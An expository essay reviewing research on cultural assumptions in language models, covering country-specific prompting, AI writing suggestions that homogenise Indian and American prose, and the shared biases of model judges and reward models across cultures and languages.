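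When the prompt did not name a country, five of the models gave answers closest to the United States' scores. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran. This is hard to explain by their training, and it may only mean that middling answers are close to those of a country with middling scores. The two models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were further from China than from any of the other five countries.

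Naming the country brought seven of the eight models closer to it overall. DeepSeek-V3.1 had one of the largest improvements. Its total distance from the six countries fell from 1,037 to 792. Luther and Brown report this as a 30.87 percent decrease, but they divided by the smaller number, and the actual decrease is about 24 percent. Llama 3.1 moved away from the named country in five of six cases.

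The most striking failure was with France. When prompted to answer as a French respondent, all eight models gave answers closer to the United States than to France. GPT-5's answers were 159 points from France and 75 from the United States. A French user would have been worse off on average with this prompt, which raised the models' total distance from France by 14 percent.

A prompt that makes a model's answers right on average may still produce stereotypes. Veselovsky and colleagues had five models write 30 versions of each of 24 short stories, with and without a country in the prompt. The stories resembled one another slightly more when the prompt named a country. On a scale where identical texts score 1, average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 in Gemma2-9b and from 0.317 to 0.324 in GPT-4o. Some increase is inevitable, since stories all set in Turkey will share place names. But a model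 judge also rated the stories as more stereotypical when the prompt named a country. Adding *v* to the internal state largely avoided these problems, keeping the stories as varied as before and making them less stereotyped.

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) points to a related problem in models that play survey respondents. A model can get a country's average roughly right and still fail to represent the people who differ from that average. Agreement about what a nation is like also does not prove accuracy, since the paper cites an older finding that people from different backgrounds largely agree on national character but describe it in ways that do not match the average personality of the people described.

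The step-by-step prompt from CAPRI has a different weakness. Users don't have to state their culture, but the model has to guess it from a name or a phone number. A user named Antoine who grew up in Chicago would get oven temperatures in Celsius. The researchers acknowledge this risk and chose to study units of measurement partly because a wrong guess does little harm. For a matter such as how to treat a guest's present, asking the user would be safer.

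### Predictions that barely change with the year

Naming a country also leaves the year unspecified. In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) collected 10,360 cases in which a survey asked people in the same country the same question in two different years between 1985 and 2022. They asked six models, including GPT-5.4, what percentage of people would have chosen each answer in each year. One question was whether army rule is a good way to govern Bangladesh.

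| Answer | 1996 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% |

The change can be measured by adding up the percentages from the top and comparing the running totals. These are 1.0, 6.8 and 29.9 in 1996, and 13.1, 39.0 and 61.2 in 2018. The gaps are 12.1, 32.2 and 31.3 points, which average 25.2, or 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Saha and colleagues call a shift of 0.20 or more very strong. Yet "very bad" was the most common answer in both years, so a test that accepted only the most common answer would have missed the change.

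The models got the direction of the larger shifts in opinion right but underestimated their size. When opinion had changed at least moderately between two surveys, a model's predictions for the two years were both closer to the same survey in 80 to 87 percent of cases. Each prediction was closer to its own year's survey in only 9 to 15 percent of cases. Ignorance of the countries is not the main reason, because Saha and colleagues had first removed the quarter of questions that each model answered worst. Specifying the year in the prompt helped little overall, so someone who asks a model to answer for Bangladesh in 2018 may get an answer that fits 1996 better.

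## People who use a model built on another culture's assumptions

A man in Indonesia asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, how to handle a family dispute. It answered in flawless Indonesian that he should put his own preferences first, speak directly, and consider cutting off relatives who didn't respect his boundaries. Something about the advice seemed wrong to him, and he mentioned it to a friend, the anthropologist Gareth Barkin, who has studied Indonesia for more than 30 years. Barkin writes in The Jakarta Post that consensus and harmony within the family tend to matter more in Indonesian social life.

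This reply assumed that a family dispute is between individuals with separate preferences, and that a person can manage without an uncle. Its advice makes sense if both assumptions hold. Unlike the reply about the late dinner guests, it got no facts wrong.

Barkin then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English and Indonesian about education, responsibility and well-being. He also asked about Indonesian terms that are hard to translate, such as *gotong royong*, a tradition of mutual help within a community. When he asked about *pendidikan* (education), the answers focused on individual development, critical thinking and preparation for work. They mostly left out ethical discipline, which Indonesian education has long emphasised.

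*Malu* is usually translated as "shame" or "embarrassment", but anthropologists describe it as an awareness of one's position among other people. Someone might feel it after speaking out of turn in front of elders, or when a relative's behaviour reflects badly on the household. When Barkin asked the models to define the word, they mentioned this social side. When he used it in a scenario without asking what it meant, all three treated it as a private emotion, and one typical answer recommended self-reflection and building confidence. The models could describe the concept but did not apply it, much as CAPRI's models could name a user's country and still choose the wrong unit.

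Barkin calls this "epistemological persistence", meaning that the model changes language but keeps its way of reasoning. His employer, the University of Puget Sound, summarises the research by saying that AI tools think with an "American mind". That claim is much broader than a small qualitative study can support. Neither the newspaper article nor the university's summary gives the number of questions, the number of repetitions or the model versions. Unlike a rating from 1 to 7, a study like this can show that an error occurs and what it looks like in a real answer. To show how common the error is, Barkin would need many more scenarios and readers who did not know what he expected to find.

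The *pendidikan* result also needs a comparison group, as Bartlett's experiment did. If teachers in Jakarta answered the same question, many of them might also mention jobs and critical thinking. This objection applies less to the *malu* result, because the models' own definitions show that they left something out.

### Noticing, misreading and adopting

Barkin's friend noticed the mismatch, so he could ignore the advice or ask again. To notice a mismatch, a user has to compare the answer with what people around him would say, and an answer in good Indonesian gives him little reason to make that comparison. Other kinds of checking don't help much. *Trustworthiness of AI in academic writing* (2026) surveyed 189 students at five Indonesian universities and interviewed 15. The students worried about privacy and copyright. Those interviewed checked AI output to make sure they were using it ethically,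 but such a check wouldn't catch an assumption about families.

A user may also misread a model's answer by filling it in with her own assumptions. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman to be open with her uncle about what she needs. She might take this to mean that her mother should speak to him, because that is how people in her family raise a complaint openly. This may work better than speaking to him herself, but if she later reports that her uncle took offence, the chatbot will give advice about a conversation between the two of them that never happened. *Cultura Ignota*, a conference abstract, warns of this kind of miscommunication when a model performs a different culture from the one its user expects.

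Barkin cites the anthropologist Brian Larkin, who found that Muslim viewers in Kano, in northern Nigeria, took Bollywood films to support Islamic ideas of proper conduct. Barkin argues that people can reinterpret foreign material to suit themselves only when they know where it comes from, and that a chatbot's advice has no visible origin. Knowing the origin probably helps, but it does not prevent mistakes. The American woman in Steffensen's study knew that she was reading about an Indian wedding and still decided that the groom had married beneath him.

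Finally, the user may adopt the model's assumption. The man with the family dispute could have come to see the dispute as a problem of boundaries without deciding to. This is hard to detect in a single conversation, since nobody knows what he would have thought without the model. Researchers can look for it by comparing groups of people who write with and without a model's help.

### Indian and American writers with the same autocomplete

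Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in the country where they were born. Each wrote four short texts in English: one about a favourite food, one about a favourite public figure, one about a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. While they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans saw GPT-4o suggestions of up to ten words, which they could accept by pressing a key. The others wrote without AI.

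| | Indians | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Time per text without AI | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Time per text with AI | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Time saved | 35% | 30% |
| Average share of suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Average share of the final text from AI | 53% | 42% |

According to the paper's abstract, Americans gained more, but the two groups saved similar amounts of time, with no significant difference between them. The abstract's claim depends on a measure of speed per suggestion, which divides a writer's words per second by the number of suggestions accepted. If two people both write 0.4 words per second, but one accepts two suggestions and the other accepts four, they score 0.2 and 0.1. The measure also doesn't subtract the speed at which people write without AI, so people who accept more suggestions will tend to appear to gain less from each. Agarwal and colleagues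 left out texts with more than seven accepted suggestions, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

They also argue that the suggestions suited Indians less well, because Indians edited or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5 percent of their texts, compared with 59.4 percent for Americans. They report this gap as highly significant, but they tested it on 100 random resamples of the same texts, and with enough resamples almost any gap becomes significant. For 144 Indian and 116 American texts, the standard error of the difference is about six points, so a four-point gap could easily be chance. The Indians relied more on the suggestions, but there is no good evidence that they benefited less.

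The evidence that their writing changed is better. Agarwal and colleagues compared embeddings of Indian and American texts on the same topic. The average similarity was 0.48 when neither group used AI and 0.54 when both did. To see which group's writing had shifted more toward the other's, they compared each group's AI-assisted texts with the other group's unassisted ones. AI moved Indian texts toward the Americans' unassisted style (*d* = 0.22) more than it moved American texts toward the Indians' (*d* = 0.12), though both effects are small.

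A program trained to identify a writer's country was right 90.6 percent of the time when people wrote without AI and 83.5 percent when they wrote with it. On the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55 percent of the AI-assisted emails, so the program could barely tell the two groups apart. The emails were requests for leave, which need not mention a dish or a festival, so the groups must have become more alike in their phrasing. Correcting the Indians' grammar cannot explain much of this, because AI reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

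These results may mean that GPT-4o drew everyone toward its own style, which is closer to American writing, rather than that it taught Indians to write like Americans. Texts also became more alike within each group, which fits this explanation. Indians would then have moved further partly because more than half of their text came from the model. Agarwal and colleagues reply that heavier reliance on AI is itself a cultural difference and should not be removed from the analysis. Keeping it in is reasonable for predicting what will happen to users, but it doesn't show whether the same suggestion changes an Indian's writing more than an American's. Researchers could help settle this by having GPT-4o write the same texts by itself and measuring how far each group had moved toward them.

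People's choice of topics changed much less. The first festival GPT-4o suggested was always Christmas, but only 3 of 24 Indians wrote about Christmas without AI, and 5 of 36 did with it. Without AI, 13 of 24 Indians chose an Indian public figure, compared with 16 of 36 with it. Pizza and sushi were always among the first foods suggested, and the number of Indian participants' texts about sushi rose from none without AI to three with it. These numbers are too small to show a change in preferences.

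Once an Indian writer had typed "Diwali", the AI's suggestions were about Diwali, which made it harder to see anything foreign in them. One writer working without AI describes worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with the family, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows, while one working with AI describes lights, sweets, gifts and happy family gatherings. A writer without AI explains that Malabar biryani uses nutmeg and goes well with date chutney, while one with AI praises its rich flavours and aromatic rice. Different people wrote these texts, and the AI-assisted account of Diwali does mention oil lamps and fireworks, so these examples only illustrate the change and can't show how large it is.

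The same person can reject one of the model's assumptions and adopt another a sentence later. Someone writing about Diwali will easily see that the model's suggestion of "Christmas" is wrong, but may accept "a time for family gatherings" because it is true of Diwali and most other festivals. An Indian reader would learn nothing from that phrase about what the writer's family does for Diwali.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) uses a design that could help separate changes in ideas from changes in wording. Native and non-native speakers of English wrote metaphors without AI, with ideas from AI, or with AI polishing their own ideas. Non-native speakers could use the AI in their preferred language. If polishing preserves writers' ideas but AI suggestions replace them, the safest way to use a model is to polish a text the writer has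 already thought through.

### How adoption can look like understanding

When two people talk, fewer corrections usually mean that they understand each other better. With a chatbot, corrections may also become rarer because the user has begun to describe the problem in the chatbot's terms. If the man in Indonesia next asks how to enforce his boundaries, the model will answer easily because his question now rests on the same assumptions as its answers. He may feel that it finally understands his situation, even though it has no new information about his family.

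The acceptance rate in the autocomplete experiment is similarly ambiguous. Participants accepted 9.2 percent of the suggestions they saw in the first third of a text, 12.1 percent in the second and 15.9 percent in the last. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the model made better suggestions once it had more context. But that context included phrases the model had supplied, so it was partly continuing its own prose. The rise could mean that the model was adapting to the writer or that the writer was adapting to the model. A developer who measured quality by acceptance rate would count either as an improvement.

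Stalnaker's distinction between accepting a claim and believing it suggests a way to tell understanding an assumption from adopting it. Evans-Pritchard learned to reason about witchcraft and could still say where he disagreed with the Azande. Similarly, a user who understands the advice about boundaries should be able to say what it assumes and why an aunt might object to it. If he can only repeat the advice, he may have adopted the assumption without understanding it. Researchers could ask users about the advice's assumptions and possible objections to it before and after a conversation.

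Widespread adoption could also make models appear to improve. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* describes an opinion piece by Yalda Daryani, Zhivar Sourati and Morteza Dehghani, who warn that text people write with AI becomes training data for later models. If many Indians describe Diwali as GPT-4o does, a later model may match Indian writing more closely because Indian writing has changed. The opinion piece reviews other people's studies and reports no measurement of this effect.

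### Working with a model from one's own culture

If mismatched assumptions hinder understanding, people should do better with a model that shares theirs. Tan, Han and colleagues tested this in *AI models as cultural beings* (2026), using ChatGPT and ErnieBot, a chatbot based on Baidu's ERNIE models. They first gave versions 3.5 and 4 of both systems multiple-choice questions from psychological scales. The answers largely reflected the norms, values and habits of thought of each system's home country. Hu and colleagues found a less clear pattern in GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, so the result may not hold for later models.

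The second study was an experiment in which people worked on creative tasks with a model from their own culture or another one. Using a model from their own culture made their solutions more useful but no more novel, and it helped with local tasks but not global ones. Tan and colleagues attribute the benefit to flow, a state of being fully absorbed in a task. A third study found the same results in the field, using paired reports from supervisors and their subordinates.

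The contrast between local and global tasks suggests that ErnieBot isn't simply the better model, since a better model should have helped with both. But its advantage on local tasks may come from having more information about China, such as which shops and holidays matter there, rather than from shared assumptions. The flow results don't rule this out, since people may become absorbed in a task because the model's suggestions are useful. Repeating the experiment after giving ChatGPT the relevant local facts would show how much of ErnieBot's advantage remains.

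Part of the benefit may also depend on who judges the work. In *The Effects of (Dis)similarities Between the Creator and the Assessor*, Chinese and Western assessors both found stories by writers from their own culture more appropriate, but both groups rated the Chinese writers' stories as more original. Preferring the familiar may be a fair standard for a local task, because local people will use the result.

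Flow could also keep people from noticing a model's assumptions, because someone absorbed in work that is going well has little reason to stop and look for them. A model matched to the user's culture would be more useful, but the assumptions they share would be harder for either to detect.

### Users who want an outside view

Some people don't want a model that shares the assumptions of their country. A woman in Jakarta may already know that her relatives want her to keep the peace, and may ask a chatbot because she wants to hear something else. If her family mistreats her, advice to consider cutting them off could be the most useful she gets. If the model had been told to answer like an average Indonesian, it would only give her the view she was trying to get away from.

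Nationality is a poor predictor of what a person wants. Of the 24 Indian writers who worked without AI, three chose Christmas as their favourite festival, and 11 did not choose an Indian public figure. A model that assumed Diwali would have been wrong about those three, as GPT-4o was about most of the others. Preferences also differ between groups within the United States. *How Culture Shapes What People Want from AI* reports surveys in which Chinese respondents cared less than European Americans about controlling AI and more about connecting with it, while African Americans' answers resembled those of both groups.

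The Indian writers may also have liked how the AI's suggestions changed their prose. The suggestions made their vocabulary as varied as the Americans', which someone writing to an American employer might welcome. Agarwal and colleagues surveyed the participants afterwards about their background and values, but we can't tell from this whether they were pleased with the result.

These cases weaken the claim that a mismatch is always harmful, but they do not justify concealing one. An outside view is useful to the woman in Jakarta because she knows it comes from outside. Barkin reports that DeepSeek and Qwen tend to recommend silence or indirect phrasing in a workplace disagreement, whereas Western models recommend a direct, private correction. An employee who saw both answers would at least learn that they had a choice.

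Agarwal and colleagues propose that writing tools ask users for a personal profile or samples of their own writing. Asking is better than guessing from nationality, since an Indian who loves Christmas can say so. But a profile describes what someone is usually like. A person who normally defers to her elders may be asking for advice because this time she doesn't want to. The chatbot could ask her whether she hopes to avoid conflict or to get away, and explain the possible downsides of each choice.

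## Evaluators who share the model's assumptions

A rater who sees a family dispute as a matter between individuals will give a high score to a chatbot's advice about setting boundaries with an uncle. A second rater who shares that view will too, and the chatbot's developers may take the raters' agreement as a sign that the score is right.

Agreement among evaluators shows that their ratings are reliable, but not that they are valid, meaning correct. Developers can calculate reliability from the scores alone, but to check validity they need another way of knowing which answers are correct.

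In an invented example, raters A and B come from the same culture and judge 100 answers about life in another one.

| Invented answers | Number | A accepts | B accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 50 | 50 | 49 |
| Ordinary error, such as a wrong sum | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Cultural error | 20 | 18 | 18 |

They accept the same 18 cultural errors and disagree about one answer in the whole set. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

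κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which they agree, 0.99, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A accepts 68 answers and B accepts 67, so *p*ₑ = 0.68 × 0.67 + 0.32 × 0.33 ≈ 0.56, and κ ≈ 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet both raters miss 90 percent of the cultural errors, and more than a quarter of the answers that A accepts are wrong.

Suppose rater C grew up in the culture that the answers describe. She makes the same judgements as A, except that she rejects 17 of the 20 cultural errors, including the two that A rejects. She and A agree on 85 answers, and κ falls to 0.69. If a developer dropped the rater who disagreed most with the others, they would lose C, the best rater. Hiring 50 more people like A and B would make the scores look more reliable, but the 18 errors would remain.

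### Mistakes that judges have in common

Something similar happened with real judges in a test from October 2026. *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,191 riddles from 167 native speakers in 62 communities, each defined by a language and a country. One German riddle asks for the name of "the German 9/11". Germans write the day before the month, so the date is 9 November, and the answer is *Schicksalstag*, or "day of fate". Some models answered with the attacks of 11 September 2001.

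Native speakers scored more than half of the 170,520 answers from 28 model configurations. Simple rules and two model judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored most of the rest. The researchers checked the judges against about 4,000 answers that two native speakers had each scored. On whether an answer was correct, the two people agreed with each other at κ = 0.80 and the judges agreed with them at 0.79 to 0.81, so by this measure the judges did as well as a second native speaker.

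But about two-thirds of the judges' errors were the same. Both judges accepted 9.0 percent of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that native speakers had rejected, and 6.9 percent of such answers from GPT-5.5. The judges were lenient with these models, the two strongest in the test, whose wrong answers were probably the most plausible. They were also too strict with unexpected answers. Each judge rejected 25 to 29 percent of the answers that native speakers had accepted as valid alternatives to the riddle writer's own, such as another name for the same game, but only about 5 percent of those labelled simply correct.

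A second judge catches fewer errors when both judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong about nine answers in 100. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong about the same answer less than once in 100. But if they share six of those nine mistakes, a developer who trusts the judges whenever they agree will accept six wrong verdicts per 100 answers. Judges from different companies may share mistakes because they learned from much the same web text. If so, using a second company's embedding model would also have only partly checked the results of the study of metaphors for time.

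When the judges disagreed about whether an answer was correct, people disagreed 27 percent of the time, 8.4 times as often as when the judges agreed. A developer could therefore send the answers the judges disagree on to native speakers, but this would miss the mistakes that the judges share.

Percentage agreement is even easier to misread than κ. Two judges who each randomly label 90 percent of answers culturally sensitive will agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, 2026) had six model judges answer yes-or-no questions about a set of chatbot replies, including whether each reply took account of cultural cues in the request. They then machine-translated the requests and replies from English into five languages and checked whether each judge gave the same verdicts.

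On requests about violence and similar harms, Gemma-3-27B's verdicts on cultural sensitivity matched across languages 77 percent of the time. After correcting for chance, the agreement was 0.02, or almost none. Cultural sensitivity was the least reliable of the six criteria, although Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.80 on the same replies. On requests for advice in fields like finance, GPT-4o-mini was perfectly consistent on cultural sensitivity because it gave every reply the same verdict. It was also judging its own work, since it had written all the replies.

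Researchers sometimes validate a model judge by its agreement with people, but both can be wrong in the same way. *CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2026) used GPT-5 to score how well other models explained social norms, and one of its four question sets covers 145 countries. To validate GPT-5, three trained annotators scored 400 of the explanations. Its scores correlated with theirs at 0.72 to 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. Because the scoring relied on written descriptions of each norm or symbol, the correlation shows that GPT-5 applied the descriptions much as people did, not that the descriptions were right. Three people could not check the customs of 145 countries from experience. In the 78 cases where scores differed most, the most common cause was a fine distinction between subgroups, which someone from the subgroup would be best placed to judge.

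### Model judges compared with local raters

In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) checked model judges against people who knew the culture. Seven models wrote 199 short illustrated stories about managing diabetes in daily life, each set in one of five African communities. Nineteen people from those communities scored the stories from 0 (nothing recognisable or relevant) to 100 (strong cultural alignment). Five model judges, including GPT-5.5, used the same scale.

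The table shows agreement among raters as a coefficient, which equals 1 when their scores are identical. The paper gives a single range to cover the three middle communities.

| Community | Agreement among local raters | Correlation between judges and raters | Judges' average minus raters' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
| Luo (Kenya) | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
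| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 0.33 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |

The judges' scores closely tracked those of the Luo raters. For the AmaXhosa stories, GPT-5.5's average matched the raters', but the correlation was only 0.28, so it was often wrong about particular stories. For the Xichangana stories, the judges were wrong on average as well. Local raters gave these stories an average of 24.5, which on the scale means weak or generic cultural detail. The judges gave them 60 to 70, which roughly means that most of the detail is meaningful and well aligned.

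The Xichangana raters agreed that the stories were poor, even though their agreement coefficient was low. The coefficient compares disagreement about each story with the differences between stories, and those differences were small because the raters gave almost every story a low score. They disagreed about which stories were worse. The five judges all rated the same stories fairly good, and a developer without local raters would have seen only that consensus.

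The Xichangana stories were in Portuguese, while all the others were in English. Raters complained that the Portuguese sounded Brazilian because it used the gerund so much. They also found it disrespectful that a character wore a hat to a medical consultation. A judge that had learned its Portuguese mostly from Brazilian text might not notice anything odd about the grammar, but the scores don't show whether the judges missed these details or took off too few points for them. The study also can't separate the effect of Portuguese from that of the culture. But the judges weren't lenient about African stories in general, because all five scored the Kikuyu stories lower than the local raters did.

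*JuICE* (2026) describes a more direct test of what judges miss, because they have to mark the errors. Three models wrote 1,050 answers to everyday requests for stories, ideas and advice, set in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia or Bangladesh. Two native speakers and two models marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers kept an error only if all the people who checked it agreed. This left 7,470 errors, which 44 annotators helped find. In one error, an Indonesian story used jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesian readers associate the scent with funerals and ceremonies.

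The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55 percent of the errors, and 46 percent of the passages it marked matched a confirmed error. Together these figures give an F1 score of 0.51, where 1 is perfect. The 46 percent figure may be too low, because a judge gets no credit for finding a real error that the annotators overlooked. But an earlier Gemini model helped find the errors, which may have favoured Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers counted only errors that people had found, no judge caught more than 48 percent.

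The six best judges did worse on errors that a reader can't look up:

| Kind of error | Share that the six judges found |
|---|---|
| Obvious language mistake | 36% to 72% |
| Wrong fact about a culture | 38% to 69% |
| Wrong associations, as with jasmine | 25% to 55% |
| Idea too broad or too narrow for the culture | 28% to 47% |
| Missing cultural context | 19% to 31% |

Missing context is hardest to find because nothing in the text is wrong. The judge has to know what a local reader would expect, just as a reader of the dinner story has to notice that it never gives the time of the invitation.

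Checking facts does not solve this. A method that compared the answers' claims with Wikipedia reached an F1 score of only 0.20, and one that used Google Search reached 0.12. One model wrote that modern Korean bakeries sometimes put black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream. Korean annotators marked this as unnatural, but a method that compares answers with documented customs passed it because Koreans often like their garlic bread sweet.

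### Raters who disagree across countries

It is fairly clear whose judgement should count for a story set in Mozambique, but not for many other questions. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of convenience store food, which Americans associate with low quality and people in mainland China associate with fresh, reliable meals. Both groups may recognise the food and still disagree about whether it looks like a good dinner.

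They wrote questions of this kind about 626 generated images of food, clothes and buildings, half American and half Chinese. Five American and five Chinese raters answered on a scale from 1 to 5. On a measure where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.86 among the Americans and 0.74 among the Chinese. The correlation between the two groups was −0.12, so if anything, images that one group rated highly got slightly lower ratings from the other. The groups nearly always agreed about which culture an image showed, so failing to recognise the subject can't explain the gap.

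The researchers chose many questions because they expected the groups to disagree, so the correlation doesn't measure how often Americans and Chinese disagree in general. All ten raters were 24 to 30 years old and familiar with both cultures, which probably made their answers more alike than those of most people. The researchers repeated the test with real photographs of 30 pairs of subjects and again found almost no correlation between the groups.

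Six model judges, three American and three Chinese, rated the same images. The table gives the average distance between their ratings and each group's, in points on the scale.

| Images | Distance from American raters | Distance from Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |

On Chinese images, the judges, including the American models, were much closer to the Chinese raters. A model's country of origin shifted the balance by only about 0.1 of a point. This lean toward China may seem surprising given so much evidence of American defaults in models' answers.

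The models' ratings are closer to the Chinese raters' partly because the models rarely give low scores. Only 6 to 16 percent of each model's ratings were 1 or 2. On images that the American raters scored 2 or less on average, the models gave a 1 or 2 between 10 and 24 percent of the time. The Chinese raters were often more generous on the disputed images, so any judge that avoids low scores will appear closer to them. Leniency doesn't explain everything, though. When prompted to answer as Americans, the judges gave more low scores, but five of the six remained closer to the Chinese raters on Chinese images.

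Averaging the two groups' ratings would hide all of this. If the Americans give a meal 2 and the Chinese give it 5, the average is 3.5. A judge that answers 3.5 would look perfectly accurate, although it would be 1.5 points away from each group.

### Correct rankings and misleading scores

Developers often validate a judge by showing it two answers and checking whether it gives the better one a higher score. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) found a bias that this method cannot detect. They used eight evaluators to score pairs of requests and replies in English and in professional translations into 22 other languages. Four were prompted model judges, and four were reward models, which developers train to give the numerical scores used in later training.

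The same content received different scores in different languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic versions got some of the highest scores, and English, French and Italian versions some of the lowest. The prompted judges' averages differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The reward models tended to give higher scores to languages with less text on the web (rank correlation −0.81).

To see why a comparison of two answers misses this, suppose that an evaluator's score *s* is the quality *q* of an answer plus a bonus *b* that depends only on its language. For two answers in the same language,

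*s*₁ − *s*₂ = (*q*₁ + *b*) − (*q*₂ + *b*) = *q*₁ − *q*₂

The bonus cancels out, so the evaluator ranks the pair correctly however large *b* is. But a filter accepts every answer whose score exceeds a fixed threshold, so it can accept a bad answer if the bonus is large enough.

On a safety test, the reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B ranked 93 percent of reply pairs correctly in English and 87 percent in Ukrainian. With the same score threshold for both languages, it accepted 23 percent of the English replies and 67 percent of the Ukrainian ones. One user asked why free speech leads to hate speech. A poor reply that assumed this was true scored −4.51 in English, below the threshold, and 3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

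The scores follow the amount of text a language has on the web. Cultural differences would not explain that pattern, though they could give an evaluator a good reason to score a translation differently, since advice that suits one culture may not suit another. The researchers suspected that evaluators give higher scores when they are less certain, and uncertainty did correlate with higher scores. But language still predicted the score after they controlled for uncertainty, so uncertainty doesn't explain the whole effect.

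This bias is probably too small to explain the Xichangana scores. Half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 is an eighth of the range, or about 12 points out of 100. The judges' scores there were at least 36 points too high.

### What the test asks

Evaluators can agree on how to grade a question that should not have been in the test. Nguyen and colleagues compare their riddles with other tests, including Global MMLU (2025), a set of knowledge questions in 42 languages. They report that its questions did not originate in those languages. A careful translator can make such a question fluent in Yoruba, but it will still test what the original author thought an educated person should know. A model could do well in Yoruba by correctly answering questions about things few Yoruba speakers care about, and every rater would be correct to mark its answers as right.

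On riddles that people wrote in their own languages, the best model answered 79.4 percent correctly overall, but no model got more than 22 percent right in Lumasaba, a language of Uganda, or in Mongondow, a language of Indonesia. Language alone does not explain the low scores, because translating the riddles from five of the hardest communities into English closed only about a fifth of the gap to the communities whose languages have the most text.

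A program that accepted only the exact reference answer would have rejected 47 percent of the answers that ultimately counted as correct, and it would have ranked the models differently. Claude Opus 4.7 was fifth by exact match and third after people and judges checked the other answers.

### From a judge's score to the next model

Developers also use evaluators' scores in instruction tuning, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that score highly. Lee and colleagues warn that this can pass an evaluator's cultural bias on to the next model, and that the bias also affects leaderboards, which treat evaluators' scores as the truth.

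In one standard method, training multiplies the probability of each answer *y* by a factor that grows with its reward *r*(*y*):

new probability of *y* ∝ old probability of *y* × e^(*r*(*y*)/β)

The setting β limits how far the model moves. For two answers to the same request, the odds of the first over the second change by a factor of e^((*r*₁ − *r*₂)/β), so only the difference between their rewards matters.

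Suppose a model asked about a family dispute recommends setting boundaries 60 percent of the time and asking an older relative to step in the other 40 percent. If the judge's preference for the first answer doubles its odds in each round of training, the model will recommend boundaries 75 percent of the time after one round and 86 percent after two. The judge's small preference has then produced a strong tendency in the model, and if the developers use that model as a judge, it may well prefer boundaries too.

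The formula also shows that some biases do more harm than others. A bonus for every answer in Hindi cancels out when the model is choosing between two Hindi answers. The bonus matters if the model can raise its reward by switching languages, a possibility that Zhou and colleagues mention, or if developers use a threshold to decide which answers to keep as training examples. A judge that misses a mistake, like most of those in *JuICE*, gives answers with and without the mistake the same reward, so training leaves the mistake as common as it was after pretraining.

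Neither group of researchers tested the whole process. Someone could do this by training two copies of a model on the same requests, one with scores from an ordinary judge and one with scores from local raters, then having a second group of local raters compare the copies' responses without knowing which copy wrote them. Without such an experiment, the size of the effect is unknown, though the mechanism is how this kind of training normally works.

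### What local raters and separate scores can fix

Using local raters is the most direct remedy, but it takes a lot of work. The 19 people who scored the African stories also marked 18,805 details that affected their judgement and spent about 30 hours discussing the stories in groups. No company will do this for every answer its models write. Ochieng and colleagues propose using such scores to identify the communities where a model judge is trustworthy, and keeping human review for the rest. Based on their figures, a developer might trust the judges about Luo stories but should not trust them about Xichangana ones.

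A correction for each community would help only partly. Subtracting 36 points from GPT-5.5's Xichangana scores would correct its average, but its correlation with the raters would still be 0.51. Zhou and colleagues tried a correction for each language, which reduced the gaps between languages in the share of accepted answers by 60.9 percent on average. But this method needs a program to identify the language first, and that program is easy to fool. When the researchers put English phrases around Hindi content, it misidentified 44 percent of the mixed texts as English. The lower English threshold then applied to those texts, and the share accepted rose from 50 to 75 percent.

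Giving the judge better instructions has limited benefits. *JuICE* gave Gemma-4-31B definitions and examples of each kind of error. The model then found 39 percent of the errors, up from 34, but only 52 percent of its marks matched a confirmed error, down from 60. Giving it examples of only the obvious errors made it worse at finding most of the subtler ones. In *Jury Duty*, cultural prompting was not enough to bring the judges into line with American raters. Showing them examples of ratings moved them further away, even when the ratings came from Americans.

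Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group of raters separately. This takes little extra work once the ratings exist, and it shows differences that an average hides. A company that sells meals in both Shanghai and Chicago could see that a judge's ratings of Chinese food are close to those of Chinese raters but nearly two points away from those of American raters. But someone has to decide which groups to report. Separate scores for China and the United States would still hide a disagreement between Shanghai and a village in Gansu, or between 25-year-olds and 70-year-olds.

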